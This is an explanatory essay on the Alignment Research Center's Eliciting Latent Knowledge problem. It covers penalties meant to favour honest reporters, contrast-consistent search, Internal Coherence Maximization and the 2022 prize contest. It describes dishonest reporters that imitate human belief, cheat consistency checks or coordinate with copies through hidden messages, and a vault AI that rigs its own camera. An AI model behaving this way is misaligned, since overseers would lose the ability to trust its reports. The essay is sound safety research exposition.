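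Direct translation must also be the most efficient way to save time. A simulator might instead read one difficult fact from the predictor, such as which wire someone cut, and do the rest of the inference itself. ARC would still be happy to show only that honest translation was a useful strategy, so that the best-scoring reporter contained instructions for translating even if it sometimes did something else. A trainer might then be able to extract the honest part.

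Christiano and colleagues write that this counterexample "offers much more hope" than the earlier ones. They could not rule out a clever dataset that gives the translator a large enough advantage, and left the search for one to further research. They also thought checking whether a reporter's answers agree with one another might add to the simulator's work.

*Musings on the Speed Prior*, by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, addresses this optimism. A *prior* here is a preference among possible models before seeing the data, and a speed prior favors fast ones. Hubinger distinguishes two cases. In the limit of an enormous predictor and perfect inference, the speed prior disfavors the translator, because the translator's computation grows with the size of the predictor's net. In any finite case, neither net allows perfect inference, so a reporter's accuracy depends on how much computation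 goes into its answers, and the translator starts with all of the predictor's computation.

Hubinger thought the second argument was fragile because it requires training questions too hard for a simulator to always answer correctly. He still agreed with ARC that penalizing computation was the most promising approach.

He also saw a general problem with speed penalties, because the fastest way to answer a question is often to have memorized the answer. A reporter with a large enough table of stored answers could be very fast in training but useless afterward. Adding a simplicity penalty would discourage the table but bring back the problem of the translator's length. In practice, ARC advised using both penalties and trying different balances between them.

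### Cells and gliders

The SmartVault leaves a lot to the imagination, including what the predictor's concepts are. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues replace it with the Game of Life, a simulated world in which nothing is vague. The world is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, and at every step the same rules apply:

1. A live cell with two or three live neighbors stays alive.
2. A dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes to life.
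3. Every other cell is dead at the next step.

The people in this world can't see individual cells, only how many are alive in each large block, and they explain the changing counts with objects. One object, which ARC labels D, is a *glider*, a five-cell pattern that rebuilds itself one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. People also have catch-all categories for regions that are "active" or "stable", and rules such as "an active region emits a D in 2% of steps".

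The predictor uses the actual rules. It considers possible histories of every cell, discards those that conflict with the observed counts, and forecasts the next counts from the rest. To find the probability of a glider at some place and time, the direct translator adds up the probabilities of the remaining histories that contain the five-cell pattern there. The human simulator takes the counts from each history, works out which objects a person would infer from them, and reports the probability that person would give to the glider.

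To compare the sizes of the translator and the simulator, ARC considers only the parts that can become large. The translator must store the cell pattern for each object, and the simulator must store the human's rules for how objects behave. As the patterns get larger, the translator's storage grows in proportion to the number of cells, while ARC expects the rules to grow more slowly. A spaceship of a million cells, for example, may still just move to the right. At some size, the translator may therefore become more complicated than the simulator.

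In the example as ARC wrote it, the translator is probably simpler. The objects have between 3 and 13 live cells, and each takes at most a few dozen bits to write as a small grid. The table of human rules lists the sizes, movements and rates of decay of seven categories. If that table takes 1,000 bits and each of the five patterns takes one bit per grid cell, the translator is larger only when the patterns average more than 200 cells. ARC claims only that the translator could be larger.

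The argument also depends on patterns being hard to compress. A one-carat diamond contains about 10²² carbon atoms, but a translator doesn't have to list them. It can store the small arrangement that repeats throughout the crystal and the rule for repeating it. The story is more convincing for objects with a lot of irregular detail, such as people, the case ARC used in its physics example.

ARC makes a similar argument about running time. To confirm that an object is present, the translator must check every cell in the pattern, while the time needed for inference grows only slowly because the human's observations become coarser as objects grow. But a translator could save time by checking a sample of cells. If 10% of the surrounding cells are alive at random, 30 cells that ought to be alive would all be alive by chance only about once in 10³⁰ cases. Sampling could still confuse a glider with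 a damaged copy of one, and the Game of Life is sensitive to such details. Even so, the translator's time need not grow in proportion to the object's size.

In December 2022, Christiano returned to this world in *Finding gliders in the game of life*. By then, the Alignment Research Center described its approach to ELK as finding structure inside a model by searching for the "reason" for correlations in the model's output. Gliders were a very simple test of this approach.

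Suppose, for instance, that two distant sensors often register a burst of activity 200 steps apart. A crude account of the game can't explain this. If each cell is alive independently with probability 10%, the chance that a cell is alive one step later is

0.1 × P(2 or 3 live neighbors) + 0.9 × P(3 live neighbors) ≈ 0.018 + 0.030 = 4.8%

This estimate treats cells as unrelated, so it predicts no link between the sensors. An explanation of the link has to follow a pattern of five cells as it travels from one sensor to the other. Anyone who has that explanation can ask, in a new case, whether the same thing caused the sensor readings. They don't have to supply the cell pattern, the part that gave the translator a high penalty.

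The example is much easier than a neural network, because its readers already know about gliders and the game's rules. One reader asked whether the imagined scientists, who don't know how the game works, would ever have to learn the rules or could leave the explanation opaque. ELK requires that the explanation can stay opaque, since the owner of the vault will not understand the predictor.

In a related discussion, someone suggested that honest reporters should have the shortest explanations. They argued that a dishonest reporter that starts from the predictor's concept of a diamond and then does something extra needs a longer explanation of why it works. The objection was that a human simulator may never use that concept. It can rely on the predictor's model of people instead, so its explanation doesn't contain the honest reporter's.

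### Charging for late information

Another penalty uses the order of the predictor's computation. The predictor computes the predicted video last, after the events that cause it. A reporter that depends on the finished video is suspicious, since an honest one should be able to read the events directly. ARC proposed letting the reporter choose which of the predictor's activations to use and penalizing it for all the computation needed to produce them, plus its own. If its own computation weren't penalized, the reporter could read only the raw inputs, which take almost no computation to produce, and redo the predictor's calculation without penalty.

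Suppose the predictor follows events minute by minute, using one unit of computation for each. A thief takes the diamond at minute 5 and leaves behind a fake screen, which rips at minute 60. The translator can answer "stolen" after about 5 units. The simulator has to compute whether a person watching the video will see the rip, so it needs all 60 units.

The breaker replies that a reporter doesn't have to wait for the video if it can predict early what the video will make people believe. A reporter under this penalty gains by looking for any argument that already settles the answer. An honest reporter would stop when it found an argument that the diamond is really in the room. A faster one would also stop as soon as it could predict that people will think the diamond is there, whether or not it is.

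In ARC's story, a very competent robber rigs the camera before deciding whether to steal anything. He will take the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the camera is rigged, the diamond may or may not stay, but it is certain that no one will think it has gone. The table shows this on the same invented scale, with the rigging at minute 2.

| Case | What happens at minute 5 | Direct translator | Shortcut reporter |
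|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The robber gives up | "Safe", 5 units | "Safe", 2 units |
| Later use | The robber takes the diamond | "Stolen", 5 units | "Safe", 2 units |

Training can prefer the shortcut only if it saves time on some training questions without giving wrong answers on others. That requires cases in which human belief becomes predictable before the truth does and the two then happen to agree. These cases can be rare. If one question in 1,000 saves 3 units, the average saving is 0.003 units per question, so the shortcut saves time overall whenever looking for it takes less than that. With a huge predictor, each skipped step saves so much computation that ARC thought a lot of searching could be worthwhile.

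Trainers could make this harder by having operators rig the camera, steal the diamond and label the result "stolen". The simple shortcut would then fail in training, so the breaker would need a version that takes effect only when the rigging would fool even the best-informed observer. No operator can deliberately stage such a case, so the training data would have to contain some by accident. This makes the counterexample less natural, though it doesn't contradict anything known about training.

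The SmartVault's planner makes the problem with such a reporter worse, because it searches for plans that the reporter will call "safe". That search will find the rare kind of tampering that triggers the shortcut, so the SmartVault itself may rig the camera.

ARC interpreted this counterexample fairly optimistically. The shortcut reporter has to recognize arguments that the diamond is really in the room, so some part of it must be able to translate honestly. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that they could improve the speed-based penalties until a typical bad reporter was a direct translator with extra tricks. They hoped that people with AI help could then learn the tricks separately and discard them. The remaining failure would be a reporter that computes the true answer but sometimes doesn't give it, which is easier to work with than one that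 never computes it.

### Penalizing a reporter that fits too many predictors

A translator is specific to one predictor. To tell whether a diamond is in the room, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes are equal. In another predictor those nodes would mean something else, and the translator would produce gibberish. A human simulator needs to find only the videos, so it works with any predictor that represents them in the same way. ARC proposed penalizing reporters according to how many predictors they work with.

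A reporter "works with" a predictor if its answers look plausible to a person who sees the predictions. ARC estimated the number of such predictors indirectly, by searching for the smallest one. The total cost is then

reporter's size + (actual predictor's size − smallest predictor the reporter works with)

The reason for this formula is that if a translator's rules already describe much of the predictor, the trainer doesn't need extra bits to describe those parts again. A simulator reveals very little about the predictor, so the trainer needs separate bits for each.

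Suppose the predictor takes 100 million bits, the translator 30 million and the simulator 10 million. The simulator also works with a tiny predictor, whose size is listed as zero in the table.

| Reporter | Own size | Smallest predictor it works with | Total (million bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| Human simulator | 10 | 0 | 110 |
| Simulator that memorizes the predictor | 110 | 100 | 110 |
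| Simulator that checks only the predictor's size | 10 | 100 | 10 |

ARC's counterexample is the memorizing simulator, which stores a description of one particular predictor. Before each answer, it makes a random spot check that the predictor it is paired with matches the description. If the check passes, it answers as a human would; if not, it outputs nonsense. It therefore works with only that predictor, and it needs little extra computation. But the description adds to its penalty, so it gains nothing in this example and the translator scores much better.

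The counterexample works only if the predictor is simple to describe. If describing the predictor took only 5 million bits, the memorizing simulator would need 15 million in total, compared with 30 million for the translator. ARC needed a predictor with a short description but a huge number of nodes, and the Game of Life provides one. Its three rules govern any number of cells, and a predictor based on low-level physics could similarly apply a few laws to every atom.

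This predictor is strange because it must also know what the world contains. As ARC acknowledged, a good physical model needs a starting arrangement of atoms that makes rooms with people in them likely, and that arrangement includes everything the predictor knows about human psychology. The complexity helps the translator less than it might seem to. A simulator also describes how people think, so only the part of the predictor that isn't about people gives the translator an advantage. ARC doubted that this would save the penalty but left the question open.

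Real neural networks seem closer to the large case in the table. ARC itself says that the penalty has significant promise when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, and that this situation appears typical. The memorizing simulator is therefore the ARC objection to penalties that depends most on the predictor being unusual.

The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. A simulator can store only the predictor's size, rather than the whole predictor, and give nonsense answers when paired with anything smaller. No smaller predictor then works with it, so it gets the same credit as a reporter that contains a full description of the predictor. Its total penalty is about 10 million bits, and it scores better than the translator however complicated the predictor is.

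This cheat exploits the way ARC estimated the number of predictors. A trainer can block it by asking how many bits it takes to single out the actual predictor from all those the reporter accepts. There are 2^(100 million) possible strings of 100 million bits, so knowing the length alone still leaves 100 million bits to specify. The size-checking simulator's total goes back to about 110 million, and the translator's stays at 30 million. After this correction, the translator wins if

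translator's size < simulator's size + size of the predictor's non-human part

This is easier to satisfy than the plain simplicity test, which requires the translator to be smaller than the simulator. It can still fail if the predictor is short and the translation is long. Measuring size by the number of logic gates needed to run a model makes such a case less likely, because applying three short rules to 10¹³ cells takes an enormous number of gates. The correction is also harder to build, because a trainer can't list every predictor that a reporter would accept.

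### What ARC would do with imperfect penalties

Christiano and colleagues would still use these penalties if they had to cope with a powerful AI at short notice. They would train many reporters with different data and different combinations of penalties, and treat an action as dangerous if *any* of them reported tampering. A reporter that does well in training and then fails will most likely fail by saying what a human would have said, so an alarm that no human would have raised deserves attention even if only one reporter raises it.

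Under this arrangement, a penalty only has to produce an honest reporter in some cases where the others don't. A simplicity penalty that fails on a predictor with eleven layers of abstraction may still be useful on one with four. But disagreement between the reporters is evidence only if they have no incentive to sound alarming or to differ from one another.

Christiano and colleagues say they first thought the hard core of the problem was finding any training objective that prefers the translator to the simulator. After working through these penalties, they thought several could handle the simplest version of the simulator counterexample, and it was no longer clear to them that there was a fundamental difficulty. They thought such methods would plausibly work in practice against mismatched concepts. But they expected the same methods to almost certainly break down for AIs large enough to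 do their own learning or planning while making a prediction.

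## Could a dishonest reporter keep its answers consistent?

A penalty on size or speed depends on how a reporter handles one question at a time. Christiano and colleagues also considered a penalty based on comparing its answers across many situations, because a set of answers can look suspicious even when each one sounds reasonable.

Suppose a thief steals the diamond in two nearly identical break-ins, each time leaving a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still in place. In the first, the edge of the screen is just visible. In the second, the screen sits slightly further out, and no viewer could notice the edge. A human simulator reports tampering in the first case and answers "safe" in the second, while a direct translator reports tampering in both. Someone who watches only the second video has no reason to object to "safe", but someone who compares the two cases can ask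 why moving the screen slightly would have changed what happened to the diamond.

ARC hoped that checking answers against each other would repair the weakness of the speed penalty, which fails if the simulator never has to do much work in training. Honest answers are consistent because they all describe the same world, but a simulator gives the most convincing answer to each question separately. If trainers compare randomly chosen situations, it can't predict which other answers its own must fit, since a situation that varies in only 100 yes-or-no details has about 10³⁰ versions.

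In a footnote, Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A single prover trying to convince a verifier with limited computing power can work out its most convincing answers with a manageable amount of memory. Two provers who can't communicate have to agree in advance on a story that holds up under any questions, and in general they can't find one even in exponential time.

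### Checking the pattern of answers

ARC's appendix turns the idea into an algorithm:

1. Choose something to ask about and list its possible values, such as every combination of "tampering or not" and "diamond safe or not".
2. Draw many situations, run the predictor on each, and ask the reporter which value fits.
3. Count the answers to get the share of each value.
4. Ask a person how implausible it is that an accurate predictor and an honest reporter would produce those shares, and add that score to the training loss.

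A person can check whether a reporter's answers are consistent without knowing what happened in any particular situation. Trainers could choose the checks at random, but ARC preferred to search for the ones a reporter is most likely to fail.

The appendix also describes a pattern to look for. In one set of situations, the SmartVault has a 1% chance of stopping a thief and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. Some planned action sequences share an innocuous-looking feature, such as repeatedly accessing one location in memory. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt the camera, so it gives tampering a probability of 49% when the feature is present. People can notice the feature but don't see why it matters, so they still put the chance of tampering at 1%.

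The predictor therefore forecasts that the diamond will look safe about half the time when the feature is present, while people would expect 2%. A human simulator explains that forecast as a person would. People think a diamond looks safe either because the vault stopped the thief or because someone tampered with the sensors, and they consider the two equally likely. The simulator splits the 50% evenly between them and almost never reports both, because either one is enough to explain why the diamond looks safe.

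| When the feature is present | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 25% | 49% |
| Diamond really safe | 25% | 1% |
| Both | About 0.25% | About 0.5% |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | About 6% | About 0.5% |

(ARC gives 0.5% for the simulator's "both". That is the share among cases where the diamond looks safe, and the share among all cases is half as large.)

The simulator reports tampering and safety together far less often than it would if the two were independent. The direct translator's answers show no such pattern. ARC noted that in reality the two events might not be independent, for instance if the vault only has the resources for one of them. But the simulator will still show a larger negative correlation whenever people underestimate how often the diamond will look safe. When they overestimate it, the correlation goes the other way. Trainers can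 find out which applies by checking a sample of forecasts against what the camera shows.

### Playing the "look consistent" game

The breaker replied that a bad reporter could stop imitating people and play what ARC calls the "look consistent game", giving whatever answers pass the checks people can apply. The penalty fails if such a strategy exists and takes less computation than honest translation.

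ARC suspected that some strategy for cheating the consistency checks always exists. Otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth, whereas people choosing between explanations usually look for simplicity and past success as well as consistency.

ARC sketched in some detail how a reporter could cheat the correlation check. The reporter starts with the human simulator's answers. It then looks for features of the situation that would make those answers show a telltale correlation, and shifts its answers in the opposite direction without changing what they imply about the footage. After enough adjustments, the reporter gains more from improved consistency than it loses by no longer answering exactly as a person would.

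This reporter can look more consistent than an honest one by adding correlations that the check rewards. The honest reporter then has no advantage on the consistency penalty, even if it uses less computation. An ideal check would give the direct translator the lowest possible penalty, but such a check is hard to design when the people who judge plausibility have mistaken models of the world. ARC had very little idea whether this problem was fatal to the whole approach.

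The dishonest reporter must also keep its answers consistent without using much compute. Most of the computation depends only on how people think, so it doesn't grow with the predictor. But finding out in which direction people are wrong about the footage seems to require running the enormous predictor several times. ARC's way around this was to use a model of intermediate size, good enough to catch people's errors but small enough to run often. If the human's net has size N, the intermediate model might have size 2N and the predictor 10¹² × N.

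If compute is proportional to size and the reporter consults the intermediate model a million times, cheating takes 2,000,000 × N compute, or 1/500,000 of a full pass through the predictor. That is much less than a translator needs if it has to examine the whole predictor. But an honest translator that needs only a millionth of the predictor takes 1,000,000 × N, half as much as cheating. As with the simplicity and speed penalties, the breaker gets to choose these quantities.

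Another reason to doubt the story is that the human net already belongs to the best-informed person the budget can produce. It seems this person might also have learned an intermediate model that is only twice as large and corrects their mistakes. The breaker therefore has to assume that gradient descent can find this model and people can't. That assumption doesn't contradict the rest of the story, but it is one more pessimistic assumption.

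Christiano and colleagues called their argument for the counterexample "very far from watertight" and thought it quite possible that some consistency check would give direct translation a large computational advantage.

### Could reporters coordinate?

A reader of ARC's report objected that the comparison with separated suspects assumes the suspects can't communicate. A very capable reporter that realized it was being compared with copies of itself might leave hints for them in its environment, and the copies could then tell the same false story.

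ARC accepted that in the worst case this objection defeats every proposal in its report, including those with no consistency check. It gave several reasons for not starting there:

- Training could raise the probability that a reporter gives to answers matching the other copies' answers, instead of rewarding its score in the game. The apparent aim is that training never reinforces an action that changed what the other copies said. A model might still cheat for purposes of its own, but such a model could do harm in much more direct ways.
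- If the model searches for ways to communicate, some part of it must evaluate the options. Trainers could try to elicit that part's knowledge first. ARC admitted that this would be messy.
- If the model doesn't search for them, the only thing pushing towards hidden communication is gradient descent, which ARC considered a fairly weak opponent.

ARC thought isolation could plausibly succeed here. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. If it became efficient enough, say needing about ten times the ordinary amount of computation, trainers could run every reporter under it and close off the hidden channels. The ARC author who suggested this would not have bet on it without much more thought.

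The objection also doesn't apply to the human simulator, which can fail without being aware of its training. It is relevant only to an AI that plans, and ARC already expected its methods not to work on such an AI.

Several people suggested a simpler use of agreement, in which a developer trains many reporters on different data or from different random starting points and keeps those that agree with the majority. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) answered that this can help only if some of the reporters are already direct translators. If eight out of ten are human simulators, those eight will agree with one another because they imitate the same people, and the majority vote will discard the two honest ones. If training tends to produce simulators, selecting for agreement will tend to favor them further. ARC's practical advice is the opposite, to take an alarm seriously even if only one reporter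 raises it.

### Looking for truth without labels

Experiments on language models have tested a much simpler kind of consistency. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues reasoned that a statement and its negation can't both be true, and that few features of a model's internal activity other than truth would fit this rule. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), looks for a feature that does.

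It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The language model reads both versions, and CCS records its activations. It then subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and does the same for the "No" versions, so that a probe can't succeed merely by recognizing the last word. The probe turns each version into a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimizes

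loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻]²

The opening term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the other penalizes hedging.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Inconsistency | Hedging | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The bottom two rows have the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine which of a probe's two answers means "true". Burns and colleagues evaluated each probe under both readings and took the better score. They also described how statements joined by "and" could in principle be used to identify the correct reading.

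"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested contrast-consistent search (CCS) on six language models and ten sets of questions, on subjects from film reviews to common sense. The averages below exclude one model, which had already trained on nine of the ten sets. CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for their bias towards particular answers, and a probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%. CCS was about half as sensitive to a question's wording as asking directly.

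The test closest to ELK put wrongly answered questions before each new one to lead the model into answering wrongly too. This had little effect on most of the models. UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9% when it was asked directly, while the accuracy of a CCS probe on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is good evidence, from one model, that a probe can keep finding the right answer when the model's output gets worse.

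A human simulator passes this test easily, which is a problem for ELK, because people who believe that the diamond is safe also reject the claim that it isn't. In the SmartVault example from the start, the deceived human is 99.9% sure of "safe", and the predictor is 97% sure that the diamond is outside. A probe that reported the human's opinion would have a loss of 0.000001, compared with 0.0009 for one that reported the predictor's. The hedging term slightly favors the more confident opinion, which here is the human's mistaken one.

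### Banana, shed and Alice's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem is much wider than human opinion. Take *any* way of sorting questions into two groups, however arbitrary, and give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 to every question in one group and the reverse to every question in the other. The probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero. A set of 1,000 questions has about 10³⁰¹ such sortings, and all of them score perfectly. Another theorem shows that any probe, perfect or not, has a counterpart with exactly the same loss that sorts the questions in whatever way one likes. (It uses a slightly corrected version of the loss.)

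The proofs show that these probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a simple linear probe can represent them. To see what training does find, the researchers trained probes on three language models, the largest being Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. They used 50 random starting points for each method.

In one experiment, researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each film review, then looked for a probe that separated positive reviews from negative ones. The methods that used no labels did well on the original reviews but no better than chance on the altered ones, where many of the CCS probes identified the added word with 100% accuracy. The feature each CCS probe found depended on its random starting point.

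Farquhar and colleagues then added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, who "thinks it is positive" or "thinks it is negative" at random. The probes tracked Alice's opinion and largely ignored the review, as a human simulator would. But the researchers suggested a more mundane explanation, that the probe may only detect whether the word in Alice's opinion matches the word in the proposed answer.

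A third version never states Alice's opinion. The prompt shows her sorting texts by topic correctly, except that she always gives the wrong answer about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The model then reads a text she hasn't judged. On texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given, and they did well on every other topic. No single word in the prompt gives Alice's answer, so this is better evidence that a consistency test can pick out a simulated person's belief. But the result is less general, since the other unsupervised methods usually gave the true topic.

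These experiments support the part of ARC's argument that a dishonest reporter can satisfy a consistency check. They are weak evidence on whether cheating takes little computation, because none of the probes predicts what a check will test and adjusts its answers to pass. The probes picked out the most prominent feature in the activations, which was often the truth until the experimenters added a distracting one. A probe trained on correct labels worked well in all the experiments, so the information was still there, and the other probes failed because they read the wrong feature.

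CCS may not have tested consistency much. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with a standard method that finds the direction in which the activations vary most and ignores consistency. The two gave the same answers more often than their accuracies alone would predict. If the consistency requirement had little effect on the answers CCS gave, then the failures of CCS are poor evidence about ARC's proposal, which compares answers across many situations and asks a person whether the overall pattern is believable. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the weakness of CCS to an unstated assumption that, once the most prominent difference between the paired statements (the final "Yes" or "No") is removed, the next most prominent one is knowledge.

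One participant in an online discussion of CCS thought stricter checks could rule out the wrong features, provided that the model represents truth very simply. A linear probe is much simpler than a procedure for calculating convincing answers. The same person wanted to see the method tried on something like a Go-playing network, which never trains on true sentences. A predictor that learns from cameras would similarly lack that training.

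Farquhar and colleagues doubted that stricter checks would be enough for language models, which can predict text better by tracking the beliefs of the people and groups who wrote it. Each person's or group's beliefs are fairly consistent, so adding more consistency requirements may not rule them out. The researchers also rejected the suggestion that there would be only a few candidate sets of beliefs, which people could list and check by hand.

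ARC's cheating reporter needs a clever search and a specially built intermediate model, but a language model may already contain a consistent set of human beliefs that a probe can simply read.

### Training on labels that fit together

Later work used coherence to produce training labels for a whole model. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which starts from unlabelled examples and searches for a set of labels that score highly on

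score = α × (how well the model predicts each label from all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The score adds up the log probabilities the model assigns to each label, and α sets how much this sum counts. Suppose, for illustration, that labelling 100 solutions to math problems by correctness lets the model predict each label with 90% confidence. The sum is then about −11. With random labels and 50% confidence, it is about −69. Counting contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both being marked correct, prevents a set of labels from scoring well by giving every example the same label.

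Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM begins with about eight random labels and adds others one at a time, repairing contradictions as it goes. It keeps changes that raise the score and sometimes keeps ones that lower it, but less often as the search continues. The researchers then train the model on the final labels.

On judging math solutions and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, this did as well as training on the correct labels. On judging which of two assistant replies was more helpful and harmless, it did better than training on labels from individual human annotators. The TruthfulQA result matters most here because labels that followed popular myths could also have been coherent, but the search mostly found the true ones, at least in a 70-billion-parameter model. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it did moderately worse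 than training on the correct labels.

Wen and colleagues also tried a task that people are bad at, deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote. Human judges were right 60% of the time on the test examples, and ICM reached 80%, the same as training on the correct answers. Using human labels as examples did not bring out the model's full ability. Burns and colleagues had hoped for this advantage, since a method without human labels doesn't copy human mistakes.

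The approach also works on a larger scale. The researchers trained a model to score replies, using 5,000 pairs of replies labelled by a version of ICM, and then used its scores to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with high-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post on the method by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, reports that an assistant based on the smaller Haiku 3.5 did better than its human-supervised counterpart. Neither comparison measures whether the assistant reports things that its judges can't see.

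In one test designed to make ICM fail, the researchers decided that the better of two poems was whichever one mentioned the sun, and didn't tell the model. ICM did no better than guessing, because labels that fit the model's existing standard for good poems were more coherent than labels based on the sun.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why such methods work and when they should fail. It defines coherence as the probability the pretrained model assigns to a set of behaviors taken together, so the most coherent set is the one with the shortest description in that model's terms. It proves that self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model closely approximates the process that generates the data. On this account, debate between AIs and repeated training on a model's own answers are related to the kind of optimization ICM does. Such training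 is not fully unsupervised, because it relies on what the model learned beforehand.

This agrees with ARC's suspicion that a consistency requirement isn't enough to select among consistent stories without a preference for some of them, and it identifies where the preference comes from. For the SmartVault, the outcome depends on what is easiest to describe in the pretrained model's terms. Suppose ICM labels 100 videos, ten of which hide a perfect theft. Whether the diamond looks safe is easy to predict from the footage alone, but predicting whether it is safe requires separating the ten thefts from the rest using the predictor's knowledge of how the tampering worked. If that knowledge is simple in the model's terms, ICM could still select the true labels. If it is complicated, the labels that match human opinion will probably be more coherent, and ICM would train the model to give them.

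## How did the 2022 prize contest judge which counterexamples were fair?

In ARC's report, its researchers played both builder and breaker. In January 2022, ARC offered members of the public $5,000 to $50,000 to play the builder, so it had to state in advance which counterexamples a strategy needed to survive.

### A rule about new assumptions

Entrants could win a prize from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) without solving ELK. A strategy won at least $5,000 if it handled every counterexample ARC had described so far, so that "the breaker would need to specify something new about the test case" to defeat it. ARC reserved $50,000 for a strategy that it had not considered and that either looked promising enough or could be broken only with a new idea.

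ARC listed nine features that the breaker could assume without having to justify them. Six concern the two Bayes nets and come from the counterexamples to penalties. For example, translating the predictor's concepts can take any amount of computation while imitating a human stays easy. The other three concern tampering. The breaker could assume that the predictor can predict tampering that looks innocent to people, that nothing anyone does afterward will reveal it, and that people see no resemblance between it and the kinds of tampering they can detect.

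In the announcement, ARC also warned entrants about a general move it called "get what you train for". Whatever score an entrant proposed, the breaker would imagine a reporter that picks its answers to get the best possible score. The entrant then had to explain why training wouldn't produce such a reporter, or why the strategy would work anyway.

Under this rule, the judges asked only whether a counterexample needed an assumption that was not yet on the list, so nobody had to estimate how likely it was. This test can rank strategies differently than probability estimates would. Suppose one strategy fails whenever three listed features all hold, each with an independent probability of 80%, and another fails whenever a single unlisted feature holds, with a probability of 60%. The second strategy would win $5,000 and the first would win nothing, even though the second fails more often (60%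 of the time, compared with 51%).

ARC could also use an assumption in a counterexample without awarding a prize if an earlier proposal had forced ARC to make it. ARC gave retroactive prizes to David Dalrymple ($5,000), Ramana Kumar ($3,000), John Maxwell ($2,000) and Yonadav Shavit ($1,000) for proposals they had made before the contest. It then added the counterexamples that defeated those proposals to its list, and later entrants had to beat those counterexamples too.

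### What the judges counted as free

By March 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. ARC wrote that most entries explored approaches it had considered too, and that it had underestimated how often entrants would come up with the same ideas.

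The judges had reviewed 30 proposals from 25 people by the middle of the contest. According to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), they awarded $70,000 in that round and would also have given Holden Karnofsky $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board.

The table shows which counterexamples required the breaker to make a new assumption. ARC explained its judgments about the random seed, the hidden messages and the compression. In the other rows, ARC's judgment is inferred from the prize it awarded.

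| What the entrant would reward or require | ARC's counterexample | New assumption? | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that vary with the predictor's state | A reporter that uses that state as a random seed | No | Honorable mention |
| A reporter that doesn't help another model predict people | A scrambled human simulator | No | Honorable mention |
| Answers that help a second AI | Messages hidden in the wording | No | Honorable mention |
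| The same, with the wording controlled | Messages hidden in facts nobody observed | Yes | Prize |
| Similar answers for similar internal states | A predictor whose internal states aren't continuous | Yes | Prize |
| A compressed state that still answers questions | Cheap, near-optimal compression of human beliefs | Yes | Prize |
| Small changes from one reporter to the next | Separate modes of prediction | Yes | Prize |

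The random-seed reporter, which uses the predictor's state as a source of randomness, defeats a proposal to reward answers that are hard to predict. An entrant might propose this because only the direct translator can tell apart two worlds with identical footage. In the SmartVault example, a person who sees an undisturbed diamond thinks there is about one chance in a thousand of a hidden theft. The reporter could answer "stolen" for an arbitrary one in a thousand of the predictor's states. Its answers would vary and fit the footage, but they would have nothing to do with where the diamond is.

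Other entrants hoped to recognize the human simulator by its contents. A reporter that imitates people must contain a model of them, so another network should be able to reuse its activations to predict human behavior, such as how unsure a person will feel. Training would penalize a reporter that made this easy. ARC replied that any reporter could be scrambled into a more complicated version whose parts nobody can reuse. In the extreme case, people could only run the scrambled reporter and look at its answers. Cryptographers consider even this plausible, and ARC thought simpler scrambling would be enough.

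Scrambling makes a simulator larger and slower, but under ARC's listed assumptions the breaker can make the translator as large and slow as necessary. Suppose a simulator takes 10 million bits and its scrambled version takes 20 million. The breaker can assume that the translator takes 30 million bits, or 300 million, so a preference for simplicity still selects the scrambled simulator over the translator. If a real predictor needed a translator of only 15 million bits, that preference, combined with a penalty on unscrambled simulators, would select the translator. So "free" meant that the trick followed from the listed assumptions, which put no limit on how much larger and slower the translator could be than the simulator.

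One entrant who won no prize proposed deliberately training an extra output to be a human simulator, by penalizing it for telling the truth when people would have believed a lie. Training would then penalize the real reporter for using a similar amount of computation or reading similar parts of the predictor. The entrant also supplied a counterexample, in which the reporter wastes computation and reads parts of the predictor it doesn't need. In the contest discussion hosted by the Alignment Research Center, the entrant guessed that this counterexample was too obvious or too close to an existing one.

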